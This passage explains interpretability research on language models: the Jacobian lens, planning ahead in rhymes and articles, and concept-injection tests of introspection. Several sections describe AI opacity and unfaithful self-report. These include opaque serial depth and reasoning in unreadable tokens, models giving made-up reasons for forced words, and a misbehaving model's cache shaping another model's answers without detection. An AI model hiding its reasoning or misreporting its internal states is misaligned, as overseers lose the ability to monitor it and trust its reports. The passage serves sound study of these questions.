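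The lens is also an approximation. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and J(ℓ) averages derivatives from many texts, so the model may respond quite differently to a large change in one text. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they hold it in a form the lens can't read.

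### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the theory, assess the comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" because it gives their theory a mechanistic version that researchers can test. They also note that the division appeared through training without anyone designing it, and see close parallels in how contents can be reported and used flexibly by many processes.

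Dehaene and Naccache were less convinced about ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of something into awareness. Their first draft proposed showing a model a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at varying contrast, to see whether its J-space representation switches on at some threshold. Gurnee and colleagues later ran a related test with ambiguous input, filling the gap in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' starting vectors. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-nothing transition.

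The J-space can hold about 25 active lens vectors, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The neuroscientists suspected that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea, and a test supported this. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

A larger difference is that the brain's workspace depends on loops, in which later areas feed back to earlier ones and can sustain a thought. Within a forward pass, no layer can send anything back to an earlier one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the model's depth may partly make up for the lack of loops. When Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gave 21, then 42, then 49, in successively later layers. But the number of layers is limited, so a longer calculation has to continue at later positions.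 Dehaene and Naccache point out that generating text provides a feedback loop of this kind.

### Tests on open models

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Anthropic's models. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent run follow-up experiments on models that anyone can download. In Qwen3-1.7B, the lens vectors fell into the same three blocks of layers: an early block, a long middle block and a short late block.

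The agent also measured how far a nudge's influence reaches in six models. At most a quarter of its immediate effect carried over to the next token. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of nudges to the middle layers seemed to level off, and in a Qwen model the effect 96 tokens later was still 56% of the effect at 12 tokens. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure was 26%, so the short texts had exaggerated the persistence. Nudges to the early layers faded most slowly. These tests support the division into blocks, but not the idea, which the workspace comparison suggests, that the middle block holds information and so has the longest-lasting influence. They measure average effects, however, so a particular concept could still last longer.

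### Single neurons

Most of the variation in the activations lies outside the J-space, and the lens reveals little about it. Researchers can instead study neurons, though many had considered them unreadable because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each token, in the parts of a Qwen model that process that token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

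A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear role, explaining one token in a large model may involve a great many of them.

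*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies the Jacobian lens to what neurons add to the residual stream, instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

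They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. This fits with a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons responded up to ten times as strongly to a lens vector as to a random direction, but they responded barely more strongly to a single neuron's output direction than to a random one. A concept such as "John" may therefore influence later layers mainly through the combined output of many neurons, each of which also contributes to other facts.

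## What does the work done at one token pass on to later ones?

At every position, a transformer computes a next-token distribution, along with keys and values that later positions can attend to. Training scores only the distributions, but it also shapes the keys and values because later distributions depend on them.

### Why next-token training rewards preparation

During training, the model processes a whole text at once and receives a penalty, called the loss, at each position. The loss at position j is

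loss(j) = −ln p(xⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ)

where xⱼ₊₁ is the token that comes next in the text. Giving that token a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it 0.5 costs 0.69. For a text with n positions, the training program adjusts the weights to lower the sum

total = loss(1) + loss(2) + … + loss(n)

The weights affect this total only through the activations they produce. The program therefore calculates how the total would respond to a small change in each activation. For h(i, ℓ), the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, the response is

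∂total/∂h(i, ℓ) = ∂loss(i)/∂h(i, ℓ) + ∂loss(i+1)/∂h(i, ℓ) + … + ∂loss(n)/∂h(i, ℓ)

The first term on the right is the effect on the prediction made at position i. Each of the other terms is the effect on a later prediction, which can travel only through the keys and values that higher layers compute at position i. It may reach a later position directly, or through positions in between that read from i and pass the information on. Losses before position i don't appear because of the causal mask.

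Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the same sum in terms of the weights and identify the later terms as the training signal that encourages the model to prepare for later tokens. These terms are zero for the last layer's output because no higher layer turns that vector into keys and values, so only the very top of the network is trained purely to predict the token that comes immediately next.

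Training can favor preparing for a later word even when this makes the prediction of the next word worse. As an invented example, suppose a model is at the end of the first line of a couplet, and a is the strength with which its activation there represents the word "rabbit". Representing "rabbit" leaves less room for other information, so it adds 0.1a² to the loss on the next word, but it also takes 0.4a off the loss on the rhyme at the end of the second line. The total change in loss, 0.1a² − 0.4a, is lowest at a = 2, where the loss on the next word is 0.4 higher and the loss on the rhyme is 0.8 lower. Training on the next word alone would lead to a = 0.

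During training, the next token always comes from the text, whatever the model predicts. Training therefore rewards computation at one token that helps predict later ones, but it doesn't reward giving a token a higher probability because it would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

### Is that still next-token prediction?

Participants on one forum agreed about these gradients but disagreed about what to call the result. One argued that an activation in a middle layer isn't trained to predict any particular token. Most of the network, in this participant's view, learns to be informative about future tokens in general, and only a tiny part learns next-token prediction alone. Another answered that every gradient starts from a next-token loss, so preparing for later tokens is only a means of predicting next tokens. The first replied that a sum need not be the same kind of thing as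 its parts.

Both descriptions fit the formula. Every term comes from a next-token loss, so the name describes the training objective correctly, but it doesn't adequately describe what a given activation is for. In a text with 1,000 positions, a middle-layer activation at the first position has one term for its own next token and 999 for later tokens, although most of those 999 terms will be small.

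Looking ahead can also help with the next token. After "This object is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that hasn't appeared yet, so a model that predicts the noun will predict the article better. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, distinguishes this from the gradient argument. Thinking about later moves helps a model predict a chess player's next move, even if the model is scored only on that move. According to the post, the gradients through attention can also lead a model to give up some accuracy on the next token for better accuracy on later ones.

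*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* estimates how much each part of the gradient contributes to a feature, a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognizable. The researchers used the method to explain how the Othello network came to represent the board and how a small language model came to represent syntax. In a larger pretrained model, the features with the highest or lowest influence on later tokens tended to concern formal reasoning.

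### Up through the layers, along through the text

Information can move in two directions inside a transformer. The residual stream carries it up through the layers at one position, and keys and values carry it forward to later positions. These moves can happen in different orders. Suppose that in "Fido is a", information at "Fido" is available to attention in layer 5, and the model needs it at "a" by the time attention in layer 6 has finished. That is one layer up and two positions along, and there are three routes:

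1. The information moves up a layer at "Fido", and "a" reads it from there in layer 6.
2. "is" reads it from "Fido" in layer 5 and carries it up a layer, and "a" reads it from "is" in layer 6.
3. "a" reads it from "Fido" in layer 5 and carries it up a layer.

Information can travel n layers up and m positions along by (m + n)! / (m! × n!) different routes, which is 184,756 when n and m are both ten. The weights along each route can transform the information in a different way, and the results then mix in the same residual stream. Many routes may carry almost nothing, though, and whatever arrives has to fit in a vector of fixed size, so a large number of routes doesn't imply a large amount of information.

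### How long a chain of steps can be

The cache carries a layer's output only to higher layers at later tokens, because each layer computes its keys and values from the vectors that enter it. When the model processes "is", the cache already holds keys and values for "Fido" from every layer, but the first layer can read only its own. *information flow in transformers* describes the resulting trade-off, in which early layers receive lightly processed information with many layers left to work on it, while late layers receive heavily processed information with few layers left to use it.

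The restriction makes parallel training possible. If the first layer at "is" could read the last layer's result at "Fido", the model would have to finish "Fido" before starting on "is", and could no longer process all the positions of a training text together, one layer at a time.

It also limits how many steps can depend on one another. Suppose a model keeps a running total of numbers in a text by adding each number to the previous total. If layer 5 computes the first total, the next position can't use it before layer 6, and the one after that can't use the new total before layer 7. In a model with 96 layers, the chain ends after 92 totals, and every layer from 5 upwards has to be able to add. A model can avoid this problem for sums by attending to many numbers at once and adding them, but not every calculation can be rearranged that way.

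Writing text removes the limit, because each chosen token carries some of the last layer's result back to the first layer. A 96-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore carry out a chain of up to 9,600 layer steps. However, later tokens receive only the chosen token from the last layer, not its full vector, which may have thousands of entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, the chosen token carries at most 15.6 bits.

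*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this limit by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between points that a person can interpret, such as written tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts this depth at no more than 21,235 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B with 256,000 tokens of text. The figure is far larger than the number of layers because each layer contains many elementary operations. DiffusionGemma, a related model that revises a block of text in repeated rounds, has a depth of at most 23,571 if its intermediate drafts count as interpretable. If they don't, its depth over 48 rounds is roughly 48 times larger.

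The definition of "interpretable" is partly a matter of choice. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers counting any small, discrete token as interpretable. A model that reasons in non-word tokens would then score as well as one that reasons in English, though nobody could follow the first model's reasoning by reading it.

### Stored for later, or useful by accident

The gradient argument shows that training rewards preparation, but not how much of it models learn. Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two reasons why an earlier activation might help with a later token. In pre-caching, the model computes something for later use that is irrelevant to the current prediction. In the alternative, which they called breadcrumbs, the features most useful now also happen to be the most useful later.

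To separate the two, they trained models "myopically", blocking the gradient from each loss to the activations at earlier positions. Such a model can't learn to prepare information in advance for later positions, but it can still learn which information to extract from earlier ones, because the weights that produce keys and values count as part of the later position's computation. The difference in loss between the myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much preparation helps.

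They first built a task that demands preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It must output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The model copies xₙ when the switch is off and adds up the sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. A two-layer model can compute one sine at each position in its first layer, even though the sine has no immediate use there, and add up ten of them in its second. If the sines aren't computed in advance, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

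At p = 0.3, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. Linear probes could recover the sine of ten times the current number after the first layer of the ordinary model. They couldn't have computed it themselves, because a number has almost no linear relationship with that sine. The ordinary model did far better than the myopic one even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine.

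Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, with earlier activations supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Using earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94% of the benefit did not require preparing for later tokens. The third version could concentrate on the next token because another model had done the preparation, but it gained only 0.02. A small GPT-2 evidently gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help with later ones.

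In the Pythia models, the gap grew with size, from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. Those experiments started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have had to unlearn their reliance on pre-caching, and the gap could partly reflect how far that unlearning had progressed. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for information to become useful much later. In 2024, the evidence pointed to breadcrumbs in small models and more pre-caching in larger ones, but every model in the study was very small by current standards.

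### A carrot and a rabbit

A year later, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word until the end of the line, then choose a word that made sense and rhymed, using a separate computation for each requirement.

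They used a second network to break the model's activations down into features, then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". An important group of these features was active at the line break, before the second line began. The sound of "it" had activated features for rhyming words, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The line-break token is the same in every couplet, so the candidate words were present only in the activations.

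The researchers then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also suppressed both rhyming words and added "green" at one position at a time, and the last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

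The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features fed into features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed both the word "rabbit" and the comparison.

In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line with "rabbit" added ended in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

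These edits are strong evidence that a word the model hasn't written yet can shape the text leading up to it, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or their method had missed the planning.

### An accountant needs "an"

Anthropic's model is closed, so other researchers have studied open models. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model creates, at an early position, a representation that affects a word it writes later. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

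*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires both, and explains why decoding a later word from the activations isn't enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its later tokens, but the task needs no plan. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". This would be backward planning only if that representation also caused the model to write "is", which is the obvious next word anyway.

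Researchers tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the answer is "accountant". All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest never chose it.

When a model had succeeded, switching off its features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. When it had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither edit had much effect on cases that needed "a", the more common article. When Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so the noun's features must act largely through other features, such as those for the article, rather than directly on "an". The larger models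 also handled cases like "there is 1 dog left", where the verb has to agree with a number the model hasn't written yet. These cases are harder to explain by supposing that the model treats the phrase as a single unit, as it might with "an accountant".

Maar and colleagues found signs of the same ability in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion weights, on questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" and "heart". Adding a steering vector to the activation at the question mark pushed the model from one noun towards the other. In all 23 models, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to match.

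Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model picks the right article on its own, while Maar and colleagues tested whether steering it with a vector can change how often it picks each article. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun even in some models that usually failed the task, so a small model may contain the mechanism without using it reliably. A weakness of the steering result is that each vector may carry information about the article as well as the noun, because Maar and colleagues made it from the average difference between questions with one answer and questions with the other.

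### Couplets in open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed towards a later word and if subtracting it early removed that word and changed both the next token and at least one other token before the later word. No feature met these criteria at any point in the line. In what the researchers call improvisation, features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sound and for the compulsion in "had to grab".

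The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python code refers to as x[1]. A feature for "1" was active well before the model wrote that number. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early, and the program failed its test. The evidence is less convincing in another task, where the model had to calculate tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The earliest planning feature for the "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, and the model has gathered very little context after a single attention step. The feature may make the formula more likely even if the model hasn't settled on it at that point.

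Maar and colleagues concluded more broadly that all 23 models they tested planned rhymes to some degree. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. Gemma2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

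Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. But the vector may simply have made the model treat that line as if it ended in a different sound, which would change the rhyme even if the model used that sound only when choosing the last word of the second line. To test the words in between, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Every model restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the models produced the new sound about as often as they restored the original sound in normal lines.

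The conflict with Nainani and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They searched for a plan to write a particular word, while Maar and colleagues searched for a plan to reach a particular sound. A model can carry the sound of "grab it" forward and favour phrases that fit that sound without having selected either "rabbit" or "habit". Nainani and colleagues also based their negative result on a single couplet.

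Hanna and Ameisen's results on couplets are harder to reconcile with this. Their largest Qwen3 model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then took the second lines the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering hadn't made the new rhyme easier to reach.

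In this test, the first line and the steering were both still present, and together they may have mattered more than anything in the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed both, so only the words in between could help. The studies are compatible if those words make the rhyme slightly more likely while the model gets most of its information about the sound from the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training does little to make models plan backwards. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

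### Readable but unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what a probe can find at the line break with what the model uses there. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes, up to 70 billion weights. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models in all three families. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

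The researchers then replaced the activation at one position with the activation from a couplet that had a different rhyme, one layer at a time. If later tokens relied on that activation, the model should have switched to the other rhyme. The largest model in each family gave these results:

| Model | Rhyme decodable at the line break | Replacing the line break's activation | Replacing the last word's activation |
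|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Switches the rhyme in up to 63% of runs | Works in early layers, fails after about layer 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost no effect | Works at every layer |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost no effect | Works at every layer |

In Qwen and Llama, the line break probably contains the rhyme because attention copied it there from the last word. Later positions make little use of this copy and read the sound from the word itself. In Gemma-3-27B, later positions rely on the line break instead. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what those heads had read from the last word, the model switched rhymes in 57% of runs, close to the 63% they got by replacing the entire activation. The 63% comes from only five pairs of couplets, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

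The model may still use the line break even when a replacement there fails to change the rhyme. The original last word is still in the cache and still favors the old rhyme, so it could outweigh a replacement that would have had some effect alone. But the result shows that in most of these models, decoding a future rhyme at a position is a poor guide to whether changing that position will change the rhyme.

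Maar and colleagues independently found that Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B both respond to steering at the line break. In four of Gemma2 9B's couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect. Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, because one with 9 billion weights does and one with 70 billion doesn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses it, like the two Gemma models.

### How far ahead the preparation reaches

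The couplet experiments test one kind of target at a time. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure the reach of preparation in general. They trained small models on several tasks and used another network to compress the activations into a limited set of codes. One code, A, summarized all the model's work on the prompt below the last layer. Another, B, summarized the last layer's vector at a later position. The mutual information between them is

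I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

It is zero if the codes are independent. If each has two equally common values that always match, it is one bit.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. It stayed high in a path-finding task, where the prompt listed the connections in a network and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. For short routes, the model's computation on the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one might expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. Explicitly training some models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

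Mutual information can't show that the model had worked out the route before it began to write. The connections in the prompt nearly determine the answer, so even a plain copy of the prompt would share information with the later nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report a better-controlled result from puzzles with two correct routes and one decoy. With ordinary training on short routes, the prompt activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't take as about the decoy. For long routes, the ratio was only 1.45. The model had apparently begun to distinguish correct routes from decoys before it wrote the first node, but researchers would have to edit those activations to test whether it used that information to choose its route.

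## Can a model hold and read internal states that were never written down?

Suppose a model has just written the couplet about the starving rabbit, and a user asks whether it had "rabbit" in mind before it began the second line. The model says yes. The features for "rabbit" at the line break helped produce keys and values that are still in the cache, so the answer may depend on them. But the model may also have guessed from the finished couplet that the rhyme was planned, as any reader could. The answer alone can't show which happened, because the tokens normally determine the cache and the stored activations don't vary independently of the text.

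Researchers can pull them apart by keeping every token the same, changing the activations at some of the earlier tokens, and then asking a question. If the answer changes, the cause must lie in the stored keys and values, because nothing else is different. (Software that deletes text but keeps its cache entries creates a similar mismatch by accident.)

### A concept in the cache but not in the text

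Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They used concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations. To get a vector for "cats", they compared the model's activations on requests to talk about cats with those on requests to talk about anything.

Their test conversation has two turns. In the first, a user message explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, and the prefilled reply is only a pair of brackets. While the model processed these tokens, the researchers added the concept's vector in layers 21 to 42. They then switched the injection off, kept the cache, and asked in another message, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" They supplied the start of the reply, "The answer is", and recorded the probability of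 "yes" as the next token. The model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so odd wording could not have revealed the injection.

These are the averages for nine concepts:

| Prompt | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question with no document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question with an explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explains how keys and values carry information to later tokens, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), an Anthropic paper reporting that some models can detect injected concepts. Without an injection, the document raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.6 percentage points, so it created little general bias toward saying yes.

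The researchers also used the logit lens to read the layers below the output. The effect of the injection appeared at about layer 48. The reading for "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore answer "no" even though its later layers carry a strong trace of the injection.

Nobody knows why the signal fades. It may fade because chatbot training discourages models from claiming unusual abilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Uzay Macar and colleagues on a Gemma model, in which removing directions associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

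### Which concept was it?

In a separate test, the model received a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and had to give the number of the injected one. The researchers read its preference from layer 62, before the signal weakened. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of mutual information between the injected concept and the reading. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three.

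That prompt described concepts "echoing" through the model's processing and included a text on the history of introspection in human psychology. The prompt that produced 39.9% detection gave only 1.05 bits with its document and 0.61 bits without it.

With the best prompt, the reading was correct for "programming" 99.9% of the time, for "death" 89% and for "truth" 86%. For two of the nine concepts, cats and bread, it was never correct. A high hit rate can also be misleading if the same reading is common when other concepts are injected. With the 39.9% prompt, the reading was "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where "programming" was injected, but also in 43% of all trials. The mutual information of 1.05 bits already accounts for this kind of bias.

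### The same document can help or hurt

Each of the 24 prompts paired one of four descriptions of the injection with one of five documents or no document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by averaging its rate of "yes" answers with an injection and its rate of "no" answers without one, so guessing scores 50%. The prompt behind the 39.9% figure scored about 70%. Prompts that asked a vaguer question, whether some concept "seems particularly salient", scored between 68% and 84%, and did best when the document was meaningless filler. But a model could answer that question correctly just because the concept was more active than usual, without detecting any interference.

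One set of prompts falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. With the explanatory document, the model scored 84% on these prompts, higher than on the accurate ones. So even when the model detects something, there is no sign that it can identify what the researchers did.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the document had the opposite effect, lowering the score from 75.2% to 37.9%. This was largely because, with the document, the model said yes in 97% of trials without an injection. These figures imply that it said yes less often, in about 73% of trials, when there was an injection. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the same prompt.

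In another test, a version of Qwen whose fine-tuning had made it misbehave broadly built the first turn's cache, and the original model continued from it. This raised "yes" by 0.8 points on the detection question and by 11.9 points on open questions such as whether a calzone is a pizza. The other model's cache affected later answers, but the original model gave no sign of detecting it.

### Reporting a thought while it is there

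Lindsey had introduced the detection test on Anthropic's Claude models. That version keeps the injection on while the model answers, so it tests whether the model can report a present disturbance rather than remember a past one. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect a thought, and only then named the injected concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey made the injection at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Models with no chatbot training detected injections no more often than they raised false alarms.

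To test whether an injected vector simply makes the model process the text as if it contained an extra word, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", at the tokens of an ordinary sentence. The models could still repeat the sentence, and when asked what word came to mind as they read it, they named something close to the injected concept at a rate well above chance. A model can therefore retrieve either the written words or an unwritten concept from the same positions, depending on the question.

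### A word the model didn't choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to the question about the rabbit. The model is asked to read a sentence and say what word comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Normally the model says it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1's replies now often described the word as intended and gave a made-up reason for it. Injecting the same vector after the forced answer, at the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest change of the models tested.

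A model could judge the word in two ways. It could reread the sentence and infer what it would probably have said, or it could compare the word with the prediction it had already made. If it used only the words, the injection would have made no difference, because the text was the same every time. The injection after the answer tested whether any recent activity related to "bread" makes the word seem acceptable. The timing of the injection mattered, so the model must have used activations from before the word appeared.

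This result doesn't prove that the model used a stored intention. The injection may have changed how the model represented the sentence, so that "bread" seemed to fit when the model reassessed it. The model could still transcribe the sentence, so a complete change in the representation is unlikely, but a subtler one is possible. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the raw input and consulting a finished prediction.

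### Thinking about aquariums

Injection is also unlike anything in a model's normal use. Models are never trained with vectors injected from outside, so their response to one might reveal little about how they process activations they produced themselves.

One of Lindsey's tests avoids the problem by injecting nothing. The model is told to write a given sentence and, while writing it, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey compared the activations at the sentence's tokens with the vector for that word. The match was closer when the model was told to think about the word, but it was slightly above the baseline even when the model was told not to. Replacing the two instructions with a promised reward and a threatened punishment for thinking about the word produced a similar difference. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative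 phrase produced a weaker difference or none. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the written words.

This is good evidence that a model can hold a concept while it writes about something else, as in the experiment with citrus fruits and the crooked painting. But the word "aquariums" was in the prompt, so the model had a written source for it. Nobody asked the model what it had been thinking about, either, so the test doesn't show that it can report such a state.

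### Simpler explanations, and the controls

An injection could produce a "yes" in several ways that involve no access to an earlier state. These controls address the most obvious ones:

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vector is still acting on the answer | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it before asking | Detection still rose to 39.9% |
| Injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question | They asked factual questions with clear answers | "Yes" moved by less than 0.2 points |
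| Injection makes the model less certain | They asked trick questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids | "Yes" rose by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts by more than on the detection question |
| Any disturbance of that size would do | They injected random noise of equal size | "Yes" rose by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts |
| The vector creates an urge to mention the concept, and claiming detection is a way to do it | Lindsey told the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing | Detection was 18%, about the same as before |

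The trick questions leave some doubt, because injection seems to affect answers a model is unsure about, and many models are unsure about their own internal states. With the explanatory document, though, the rise on the detection question was 39.1 points, larger than on any set of control questions.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar problem in a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion weights. When they injected a concept in some layers, the model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself, so they focused on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, at one setting, the model claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts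 more often than it made either of these claims.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald mainly claim that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on the Qwen model and on Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, up to 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers reported a detection, but at most 13.9% named the right concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. The wrong names were mostly of common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced names related to it.

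Three further results separate detecting from naming:

- When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
- When they put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, naming improved by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the word alone never led the model to claim detection.
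- Wrong names came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones took from 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly early and then guesses. An injection that is still on gradually pushes the answer towards the right word.

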